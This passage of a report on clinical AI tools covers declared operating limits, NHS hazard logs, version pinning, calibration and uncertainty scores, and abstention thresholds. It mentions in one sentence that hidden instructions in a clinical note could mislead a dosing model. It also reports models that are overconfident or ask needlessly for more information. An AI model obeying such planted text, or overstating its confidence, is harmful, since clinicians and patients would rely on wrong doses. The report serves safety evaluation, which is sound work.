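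Innolitics argues that with a fixed calculator, the main risk from the language model is wrong facts. Suppose a patient with a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL says her glucose is 118, and the software records 180. The rule would correctly apply the plan to the wrong number. UpDoc averages several readings, which would reduce the effect of an occasional mistake. But if the software recorded the wrong number every morning because of her accent, the average would be wrong too. Showing her each number and asking her to confirm it would catch both occasional and repeated errors, as long as she checked the numbers.

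### What a declaration should contain

A declaration of operating limits begins with the task, the patients, the permitted inputs and the exclusions. Exclusions need their own entry because a general description such as "adults taking warfarin" includes many people on whom the developer never tested the tool. The version entry should list the model, prompt, retrieved library, dosing rules and server software, with the decoding parameters next to it.

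A repeatability requirement has to specify what the tester compares, on how many patients and how many times. It also needs an accuracy requirement to catch errors that the system repeats consistently. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), which reports lessons from the AI Airlock, warns that statistically significant differences are not always clinically important and calls for thresholds based on outcomes that matter clinically. A 2% difference in a weekly dose may be harmless even if a 30% difference would cause harm.

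The declaration should end with the conditions under which the tool abstains and the events that trigger retesting. The sample below describes an invented tool for clinics that manage warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Clinics adjust the dose using the INR, which measures how long blood takes to clot. The numbers are illustrative and are not clinical advice.

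| Item | Sample entry (all thresholds illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Task | Drafts a weekly warfarin dose for an anticoagulation nurse to review. Does not start or stop warfarin, or advise patients directly |
| Patients | Aged 18 to 85, on warfarin for atrial fibrillation for at least 3 months, with a target INR of 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Inputs | INR from the laboratory system, less than 24 hours old; prescription record; one clinic note in English, up to 1,000 words |
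| Exclusions | Pregnancy, mechanical heart valve, active bleeding, planned surgery, new antibiotic in the past 14 days, INR above 5.0 |
| Version | Exact model identifier, prompt 3.2, dosing table 7, server software 2.4 |
| Decoding parameters | Temperature 0.3, top-p 0.9, no fixed seed; the model reads each note three times |
| Required repeatability | When the supplier processes 300 test patients five times each, at least 297 get the same dose, or the same abstention, every time |
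| Required accuracy | At least 99% of doses match the answer agreed by two pharmacists, and none exceeds it by more than 10% |
| Abstention | An input is missing or outside these limits, the three readings disagree, or the new dose differs from the old one by more than 15% |
| Retesting | Any change to the version or decoding parameters; 90 days since the last test; abstentions above 15% in a week; any wrong dose that reaches a patient |

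The design resembles UpDoc's. The model extracts the current dose and recent events from the note, and the clinic's dosing table determines the new dose. Because a nurse reviews each draft, the tool counts as supervised on the FDA's grid of autonomy and harm.

The temperature is above zero so that the three readings can differ. If the model misreads a note in 2% of runs, the chance that three independent readings are all wrong is 1 in 125,000. But if an ambiguous abbreviation makes it misread the note in the same way 90% of the time, all three readings will agree on the mistake in 73% of cases. So the tool also needs to compare the extracted dose with the prescription record. Even if the tool made no errors on 300 patients, a failure rate of up to 1% would still be plausible, by the rule of three.

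### Enforcing the limits at run time

If the declaration is only a document, nothing stops a nurse from using the tool on a patient of 91. Software around the model can enforce most of the limits in this order:

1. Before the model runs, the software checks the patient's age, INR, test date and coded diagnoses. The patient of 91 goes straight to the nurse.
2. A filter searches the note for exclusions that have no code, such as a nosebleed that won't stop.
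3. The software sends the note with the declared settings, and checks that the reply carries the declared model identifier.
4. It rejects any reply with a missing field or an unknown unit.
5. It compares the three readings with one another and with the prescription record.
6. The dosing table produces a dose, and the software blocks any change above 15%.
7. The nurse sees either the draft or the reason why the tool abstained.

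Most of these checks are deterministic code. But if the filter in step 2 uses a language model, it can miss a nosebleed in one run and catch it in the next, so it needs its own repeated tests.

The software should also stop when a check can't run. If the laboratory system is down and no INR arrives, the software should pass the case to the nurse instead of using last month's result. The clinic needs enough staff to handle these cases by hand. If the software abstains in 15% of cases, a clinic with 200 patients a day would have 30 left for the nurses.

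### Hazard logs and safety cases in the NHS

Two standards govern the safety of health software in the English NHS. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use their products. Manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer. Both standards require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what controls each risk, and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

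According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions of both standards date from 2018, and health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. Recent changes to the law allow future versions to impose a stricter duty to comply, including on IT suppliers.

The standards already apply to generative tools. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* instructs organisations that adopt AI scribes to complete the DCB0160 documents, with a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework.

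Each declared limit can be listed in the hazard log as a control. For the warfarin tool, the hazard is an excessive dose that causes bleeding. Errors that vary between runs and errors that recur in every run need separate rows, because different controls catch them.

| | The model misreads the current dose in some runs | The model misreads an abbreviation in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's control | Abstain if the three readings disagree | Compare the dose with the prescription record |
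| Hospital's control | Nurse confirms the current dose with the patient | The same, and staff stop using the abbreviation |
| Evidence | Repeated runs on the test patients | Pharmacists' answers for the same patients |

The hospital has to carry out some of these controls itself. Concentric Health, which supplies digital consent forms, includes a section for them in its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. The hospital fills in this section from a filtered list of controls in the supplier's hazard log. If a hospital copies in nurse training as a control but never trains its nurses, its safety case will rely on a control that is not in place.

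The scores in a hazard log can also mislead. NHS England's template has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", but people interpret these terms in many ways, according to *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) by Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the subject. One team might score the warfarin tool's initial risk with its temperature and version already fixed, while another might score it with neither fixed. If the cloud service later withdrew the temperature setting, as happened with Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's service, only the second team's log would show how much risk had returned.

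A safety case can be laid out as a tree of claims, each with its own evidence. In a thesis on clinical conversational agents, Aftab builds one in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing such trees, and derives separate safety requirements for the whole system, the model and its data. The top claim for the warfarin tool would be that it is acceptably safe within its declared limits. The claims below it would be that excluded patients never reach the model, that the extracted facts are right, that the dosing table is right, and that nurses catch most of the remaining errors. If the supplier replaced the model, the tests of the dosing table would still be valid, but the evidence on extracted facts would no longer apply.

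Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, argues that existing safety cases assume stable logic, whereas AI needs statistical evidence and continuous monitoring. Gigiu proposes adding the outputs of explanation tools to the hazard log and safety case, but illustrates this only with a simulated sepsis alarm. NHS England also acknowledges in its review that the standards do not adequately address AI, and all 11 focus groups it held in 2025 named AI governance among the gaps. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England has not yet decided how to revise the standards.

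### Open inputs, ignored labels and changing models

No list of limits can cover everything that users might type. Under EU device law, developers are expected to define the intended use first, then estimate, reduce and monitor its risks. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that general-purpose models make this sequence difficult to follow. A model tuned to answer questions about lung cancer can still answer questions about almost anything else. The MHRA likewise warns that generative devices may operate beyond their intended purpose without guardrails.

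Developers can list what the tool accepts instead of what it refuses, and run scope tests of the kind the FDA is considering. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are out of scope, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 3% of valid requests. Five out-of-scope requests get through, and 27 valid ones go unanswered. The tests also need to include rephrased requests, as Harada's results show.

Removing the text box is more effective. The warfarin tool accepts no typed questions, so a nurse can't ask it whether the patient may take ibuprofen for her knee. Hidden instructions in a note could still mislead the model. Chatbots that answer clinicians' questions need a text box, so their declared limits will always be partial, which makes the case for letting them act without review weak.

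Users also ignore labels. A warning that the tool is not for patients with mechanical heart valves works only if a busy nurse reads and remembers it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* notes that the UK's device regulations require a product's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and that developers should reduce those risks primarily through safe design. Developers can easily foresee that users will ignore a label, so a software block is better than a warning wherever the patient's record contains the relevant fact.

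A block on using the tool outside its declared limits won't help if nobody has coded the heart valve in the patient's record, and a nurse who is refused too often may turn to a general chatbot without those limits. The hospital can check for both problems by comparing a monthly sample of actual cases with the declared limits and by asking staff what they do when the tool refuses.

A hospital has less control over changes made by suppliers. Version pinning means requesting one fixed release of a model by its exact identifier, rather than by a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer release. Pinning fails if the supplier updates the model under the same identifier, as can happen with Amazon's service. The supplier may also retire the pinned release. A hospital that runs an open model itself can check whether the file has changed by comparing its digest, a short code calculated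 from the file's contents. Harada published the digests of all three models, partly so that other researchers could confirm they have the same files. Pinning also preserves a model's stable errors, so these still need to be corrected.

Developers can prepare for necessary updates with a predetermined change control plan. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains that such a plan sets out which changes the manufacturer may make, within what limits, and how it will validate them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a full reassessment. US law provides for these plans. UK regulations do not yet, although the MHRA supports their use. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* adds that a plan needs clear boundaries and that changes must keep the device within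 its intended use.

UpDoc's clearance includes a plan of this kind. The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five: default values, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface and ways of entering data. Every update must pass all of its tests, and data imported from another source must exactly match values entered by hand. None of the five categories explicitly covers replacing a language model. Under the plan, UpDoc must assess whether any change outside the categories needs a new application to the FDA.

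A 100% pass rate is a suitable requirement for a calculator, but it is weaker evidence about a language model, because a model that fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing 100 single-run tests. A plan for the warfarin tool could instead allow a new model only if it meets every threshold in the declaration when tested five times on each of the 300 patients. The plan should also compare the old and new results for each patient, not just on average.

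According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper expects manufacturers to consider how they will monitor the underlying model for its specific use after sale. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper from the FDA's own laboratories, describes the drawbacks of each method of retesting. Fixed test sets are cheap, but their questions can leak. In one programming test that Garcia and colleagues cite, subtle changes to the questions lowered the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%. Human experts give the most clinically relevant judgement, but they are expensive and can disagree with each other.

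A second language model can check outputs continuously and may reveal drift sooner than occasional reviews would. Garcia and colleagues caution that developers must first show that it reproduces expert judgement and then keep rechecking it, because its errors carry over into the results. Its version also needs pinning, because if both models changed in the same week, reviewers could not tell which one had caused a fall in the score.

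## Estimating how uncertain an answer is

A tool can abstain from uncertain cases only if its software can estimate how uncertain an answer is. The invented warfarin tool does this crudely, by comparing three readings of the same note. Other methods use the model's token probabilities, a confidence rating it generates, or how much its answers vary over many runs.

### Discrimination and calibration

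Discrimination is a confidence score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

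Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gives each answer one of two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 10 points |
| 75% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) combines these gaps into one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and give more weight to bins that hold more answers:

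ECE = (n₁/n) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |accuracy_M − confidence_M|

Here n is the total number of answers, n₁ is the number in the first bin and M is the number of bins. The tool's ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, which equals 0.08. Its AUROC is only about 0.61, because 9 of its 21 wrong answers have the higher confidence level.

A confidence score can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A tool that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a doctor can't use the score to tell which answers to check. Another tool might state 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a doctor who believed the 95% would trust answers that are always wrong. A developer with enough test cases can fix the second tool by converting its scores to realistic percentages,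 but this can't help the first tool because it gives every answer the same score.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, so a lower score is better.

### Token probabilities

The methods differ in what access they need and how many times the model has to run.

| Method | Access needed | Runs per question |
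|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the chosen tokens | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | 1, or 2 if a separate request asks for the confidence |
| Agreement between runs | Text output, with settings that let runs differ | About 10 to 20 |
| Semantic entropy | The same, plus a way to group answers by meaning | About 10 |
| Conformal prediction | Any of these scores, plus test cases with known answers | 1 with token probabilities, about 20 with repeated runs |

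Estimating uncertainty from token probabilities takes the least extra computation because the software already calculates them. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability of the chosen letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the available letters add up to 100%. For a longer answer, developers can average the token probabilities or multiply them.

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which may be low even when the meaning is certain. If a model gives "three times a day" a probability of 50% and "three times daily" 45%, neither looks certain, although they mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 95%.

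*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 questions from US medical exams. Every model was overconfident, but token probabilities gave significantly better Brier scores (lower is better). Scores ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for the worst model, compared with 0.10 to 0.42 for stated confidence. GPT-4o, the best model, therefore improved very little.

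Customers often cannot use this method on the newest commercial models. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) excluded OpenAI's reasoning models from part of their study because the company does not release those models' token probabilities. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

### Confidence in the model's own words

When any model adds "90% confident" to an answer, it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number may not match the probabilities the model computed while producing the answer.

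*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties, made up of 655 licensing exam questions and two rewordings of each. The models had to divide 100 percentage points of confidence among the four options. On average, they gave their chosen answer 76.1% when it was right and 74.4% when it was wrong, a difference too small to help a clinician decide which answers to check.

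GPT-4o's confidence was 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong, one of the largest differences among the 12 models. That gap is still too small to separate right answers from wrong ones well. GPT-4o also understated its accuracy, since it answered 73.8% of the questions correctly. Qwen2-7B, the least accurate model, was slightly more confident when it was wrong. More accurate models tended to be less confident.

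These models are now old, and some newer ones do much better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with others on general question sets. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the rest. A high correlation does not rule out overconfidence, since a model that always overstated its accuracy by 15 percentage points would still have a perfect correlation.

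*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 was close to calibrated on medical questions. It answered 82.8% of 500 exam questions correctly with an average confidence of 80.9%, and its ECE was 0.04. GPT-4o was overconfident, answering 78.4% correctly with an average confidence of 90.9%.

The researchers then replaced the right option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option on only 19.2% of questions. Its average confidence fell to 69%, which was still far too high because every other option was wrong. GPT-4o chose the new option more often, on 38.2% of questions, but gave more than twice as many wrong answers with confidence above 80% as GPT-5 did.

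This test is somewhat unfair because the questions still contained all their clinical details, so "none of the above" would have been more accurate than "insufficient information". But a real patient's diagnosis may also be missing from the doctor's list, and a model that then picks the best of several wrong options is dangerous.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But accuracy barely changed either, because nothing was missing. A well-calibrated model should therefore have kept about the same confidence, so this test is weak evidence of overconfidence.

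Good calibration in one model may not carry over to a later model or another task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

Developers cannot count on better prompts to fix poor calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights on questions about medical images and found that no style of prompt consistently improved calibration. Repeated sampling produced better-calibrated scores than asking the model how confident it was, but required more computation.

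### Agreement between runs and semantic entropy

The simplest score based on repeated runs is the share that give the most common answer. If seven runs out of ten recommend the same treatment, the score is 70%. Semantic entropy also takes into account how the other three runs are spread. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) credits the method to Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023. It has three steps:

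1. Run the model several times on the same question, with a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. In the usual version, a second model checks whether each answer in a pair implies the other, and if both do, they go into the same group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The original method weights each answer by its token probabilities. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes a simpler version that counts the runs in each group, so it works with any model that returns text. This version calculates entropy from the share of runs in each group, using the same formula that Shyr and colleagues applied to token probabilities.

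With natural logarithms, the result is in nats instead of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a clinician asks a model ten times what to do for a patient with pneumonia. Seven runs recommend hospital, two recommend a clinic visit the same day and one recommends treatment at home, all in different words. The entropy is:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

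If all ten runs recommended something different, the score would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten agreed, it would be zero.

The score is also zero if all ten runs are wrong in the same way. If a model recommends 600 mg of paracetamol for the 18 kg child in every run, the answers form one group with a share of 1, and the score is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers of 270 mg get the same score. The method can detect an error only if the model's answers to that question vary between runs.

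The score can also be high when none of the answers is wrong. Ten runs that split 7/2/1 between 200, 225 and 250 mg of paracetamol would score 0.80 as well, although all three doses are acceptable for that child. An occasional error may not appear in any of the ten runs, which leaves the score at zero.

The score depends heavily on how answers are grouped. If the second model treated "hospital" and "clinic visit the same day" as equivalent, the pneumonia example would become a 9/1 split and its score would fall to 0.33. Long answers can instead produce too many groups. When every answer includes a detail the others lack, each forms its own group, and *Beyond Semantic Entropy* points out that the score is then the same for every question.

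*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) instead groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and reports limited loss of performance. This makes the groups easier for people to inspect, so clinicians could check whether the software had merged two treatments that need to stay separate.

### Tests of repeated runs on clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto (2025) ran the largest clinical comparison among these studies in *Mind the Gap*, testing ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten runs per question, performed best overall, ahead of token probabilities and stated confidence. In a version of the test at a temperature of 1, Llama-3.1-70B had an AUROC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.04, while Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.67.

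Higher accuracy did not always mean better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 42% of the questions correctly in that version, but its AUROC was also 0.87, so its errors were fairly easy to spot.

Discrimination also varied by specialty. GPT-4.1's AUROC ranged from 0.71 in clinical laboratory science to 0.95 in clinical psychology, excluding speech and language pathology, where it was 0.50 and every model answered at close to chance. A hospital laboratory that relied on the average AUROC would overestimate how well the score worked on its own questions.

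Grouping the answers was easy in this study because the software only had to compare the chosen options. The study also shuffled the options before every run, so the score partly measured sensitivity to their order. These choices may explain why the results look better than those of Shyr and colleagues, who compared the full text of each answer and found little connection between repeatability and accuracy in GPT-4.

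An earlier study compared three ways of estimating uncertainty in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two generations of Llama to open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. Agreement across 15 runs generally distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. Nearly every score worked better for diagnosis than for treatment, although treatment choices lead more directly to orders. Scores based on embeddings clustered between 0.8 and 1.0 and were poorly calibrated because of the high floor that Buskila warns about.

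Newer models remain overconfident on some clinical problems. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured the confidence of o1, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 by agreement and entropy across runs. All were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were worse.

Changes to the prompt can also raise an entropy-based confidence score. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models estimated where in the brain a patient's epileptic seizures began, and the researchers calculated confidence from the entropy of those estimates. Worked examples in the prompt increased average confidence by 13.75%, and reasoning written by an epilepsy specialist increased it by 21%. The researchers warn that high confidence does not guarantee a correct answer. Developers therefore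 have to recalibrate the score after changing the prompt.

Long documents need many more runs. *Reverse Probing* (2026) adapted semantic entropy to existing clinical summaries by asking a model to explain each sentence ten times. A 20-sentence discharge summary would therefore need 200 runs, but the results can show which sentences are uncertain.

Testoni and Calixto also tried a method for reasoning models that requires less computation. They counted the words and word fragments in the model's written reasoning, the questions it contained, and the occurrences of "Wait". They fitted a simple formula to these counts on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. With a single run per question, it nearly matched semantic entropy for both DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. Longer reasoning predicted more errors in both models, but "Wait" predicted errors in one and correct answers in the other,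 so each model needs its own formula. The method also requires the written reasoning, which was unavailable for the GPT models in the study.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of plausible answers instead of a percentage. The user chooses how often the list may miss the right answer, and the method sets its length accordingly. It needs a fixed set of possible answers, such as exam options or a menu of treatments, and works as follows:

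1. Collect calibration cases with known answers. For each one, calculate how badly the model did. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that it gave to the right answer.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number of cases and α is the permitted miss rate.
3. For a new patient, list every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

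With 99 calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this is 0.85, so that an answer needs a probability of at least 15% to go on the list. If the developer uses the shares from the ten pneumonia runs as probabilities, the list includes hospital (70%) and the clinic visit (20%) but not home treatment (10%). The clinician sees two options and knows the case is not clear-cut.

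The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 90% here. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) stresses that this holds however bad the model is and however few calibration cases there are. A bad model meets the guarantee by producing long lists.

Because the calibration cases have known answers, the method takes stable errors into account, which semantic entropy cannot do. If ten or more of the 99 calibration cases have no run with the right answer, each of those cases scores 1, so the threshold is also 1. Every possible answer then goes on every list, which meets the guarantee but makes the lists useless. If there are fewer such cases, the list for a child whose ten runs all give 600 mg will contain only that wrong dose. Her case is then among the 10% in which the user agreed that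 the list could miss the right answer.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. A threshold calibrated on adults at a city hospital may fail at a children's clinic. Updating the model can also break the assumption, because the old scores came from a different system.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can give lower coverage, which is the share of lists that contain the right answer. With 99 calibration cases and no tied scores, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Larger sets reduce this spread.

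A guarantee of average coverage across all patients does not protect every group. Suppose a hospital uses the method for 900 adults and 100 children. If the list contains the right treatment for 837 adults (93%) and 63 children (63%), overall coverage is 90%, but 37 children get a list without the right treatment. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual case from a limited sample without strong assumptions. A hospital can calibrate a separate threshold for children if it has enough children's cases with known answers.

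Testoni and Calixto tested a version based on 20 runs per question, with a target of 90%. The table gives the results for six common specialties.

| Model | Overall coverage | Lowest coverage in a specialty | Average answers per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 91.0% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 83.3% | 1.08 |

OpenBioLLM's lowest figure, for infectious diseases, was four points below the target. With 145 questions per specialty, chance could explain that shortfall. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Llama-3.1-70B, which missed the target in every specialty. Its lists were too short, averaging barely more than one answer.

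Machcha and colleagues used token probabilities instead, calibrating on 30% of their exam questions and testing on the other 70%. When the lists of possible answers were longer, accuracy tended to be lower and abstention more common, so a tool could pass cases with long lists to a clinician. But the lists grew more when the researchers added an option to abstain than when they deleted facts needed for the answer. Part of this growth may just be the extra option appearing on the list. The small effect of missing facts is more worrying, because clinicians often have to ask about patients with incomplete histories.

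### From a score to an abstention rule

A developer turns an uncertainty score into an abstention rule by setting a threshold. For example, *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that calculates semantic entropy over several sampled diagnoses and sends a case for further review if the entropy exceeds the threshold.

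With a calibrated score, the developer can base the threshold on the harm from an error. If a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, the tool should answer only when the chance of an error is below 1 in 50, which means a confidence above 98%. This rule fails when calibration is poor. For example, if every answer has a confidence of 99% but only 82% are right, the tool would never abstain.

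A stricter confidence threshold reduces errors among the answers the model gives but leaves more cases for clinicians. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measured this trade-off by ranking a model's answers to 1,218 test prompts by confidence.

| Answers accepted | Number | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
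| Most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

Sending the least confident 20% of answers to a reviewer removes 64 of the 89 errors from the accepted answers, compared with about 18 if the same number were chosen at random. To remove all 89, reviewers would have to handle nearly two-thirds of the prompts. Even with no errors found in the remaining 35%, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their error rate at about 0.7%. That limit is optimistic because the 35% cutoff was chosen from the results. The prompts tested inference from evidence, so a tool used to treat patients would need its own curve.

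*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B on 50 synthetic patients. Each patient was presented four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, which made 200 cases. In each case the model could either name a diagnosis or abstain. It abstained on 63 cases, and 32 of its 137 diagnoses (23%) were wrong.

The researchers then let the model request one more piece of information before it gave a diagnosis or deferred to a clinician. Right diagnoses fell from 105 to 78, but wrong ones fell only from 32 to 30, so the share of its diagnoses that were wrong rose to about 28%. This was partly because Qwen requested more information in half of the cases where it already had everything, and these counted as unanswered.

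GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash made different choices about whether to decide, ask or defer, and at least two of the three models disagreed in 137 of the 200 cases. Gemini named a diagnosis in 92% of the cases with complete evidence. A hospital that replaces one model with another may therefore give its clinicians far more or far fewer cases to review. The data set has no correct answer for when a model should defer, so the study cannot show which of the three chose best.

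Whether a tool abstains can also vary when it is given the same case again. Suppose a tool answers only when at least eight out of ten runs agree, and each run has a 70% chance of producing the most common answer for a patient's case. The tool will answer about 38% of the time and abstain the rest. Using more runs per case would make the decision more consistent, as would sending every case near the threshold to a clinician.

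A single threshold may also suit some patients better than others. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which uneven calibration made abstention harmful for under-represented conditions even though the average calibration error looked small. If a model is overconfident about a rare disease, it will answer when it should abstain. Developers can check for this by drawing a separate trade-off curve for each important group, though a rare disease may have too few cases for one.

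## Telling clinicians and patients about uncertainty

A hospital can use an uncertainty score to hold back an answer, or show the score to the person reading the answer. A warning works only if people notice it, understand it and trust it to the right degree. Notices about AI tend to mix up three messages: that AI produced the text, that the tool has known limits, and that this particular answer is in doubt.

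| Disclosure | Example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-use notice | "AI generated this message" | Ask for a person, or ask who checked the message |
| Statement of limits | "Not tested on patients with mechanical heart valves" | Decide whether to use the tool for this patient |
| Answer-specific doubt | "Repeated runs disagreed about this dose" | Decide whether to check this answer, and what to check |

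An AI-use notice is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can't help a doctor decide which of twenty drafts needs a closer look. A statement of limits rules out some patients and tasks, but it doesn't distinguish among the remaining answers. To decide which of those to check more closely, the doctor needs to know which ones are uncertain.

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to how uncertain the model is. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, point out that a model can sound confident while its uncertainty stays hidden, and warn that a fluent reply can make a clinician feel that a question is settled when it isn't. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the German trainees in general practice said that language models made them feel less uncertain, mainly by confirming what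 they already thought. One described "a false sense of security". When outputs vary, such confirmation is weaker evidence than it feels, because another run might have disagreed.

### Six ways to show doubt about one answer

Suppose a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation stopped taking apixaban, an anticoagulant, because of a bleeding stomach ulcer. The drug lowers her risk of a stroke but could make the ulcer bleed again. Ten days later, her doctor asks a model whether she should restart apixaban, and the software runs the question ten times. Six answers recommend restarting now, three recommend waiting another week, and one recommends asking a cardiologist about alternatives. This hypothetical case is not clinical advice.

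| Format | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "Restart apixaban now. Confidence: 60%" |
| Verbal label | "Restart apixaban now. Low confidence: the notes do not show whether the ulcer has healed" |
| Alternative answers | "Restart now (6 of 10 runs), wait a week (3), ask cardiology about alternatives (1)" |
| Highlighted passage | "Restart apixaban **now**", with the last word shaded |
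| Link to evidence | "Restart apixaban now", with a quotation from a guideline |
| Refusal | "No recommendation, because repeated runs disagreed" |

A percentage is compact, but it shows only the share of runs that agreed. If 60% of runs recommend restarting now, the doctor may read that as a 60% chance that restarting now is right. The two match only if the developer has calibrated the score on similar patients. The percentage also doesn't show what the other runs recommended. A split between restarting now and restarting next week is much less worrying than one between restarting now and never restarting.

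A verbal label is easy to read and can include a reason. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" 2 points out of 5. An answer that names the source of the doubt gets 3, and one that also matches its confidence to the evidence and separates known from missing facts gets 4. In the apixaban case, if the label names the source of the doubt, the doctor knows to look for a follow-up endoscopy. But the model also generates the reason, which may not explain why the runs disagreed.

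Labels can also disappear when another program rewrites the text. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models working on clinical text often removed words of doubt, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". A standard measure of text similarity stayed at around 82% and did not detect the change. A developer can reduce this risk by storing the label in a separate field that later programs must copy unchanged.

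A list of alternatives shows the doctor where the answers differ. "6 of 10 runs" is also a plain count, which she is less likely to mistake for a probability of being right. But a list also displays bad answers. If one run in ten recommended double the usual dose, the software would show her a dangerous option.

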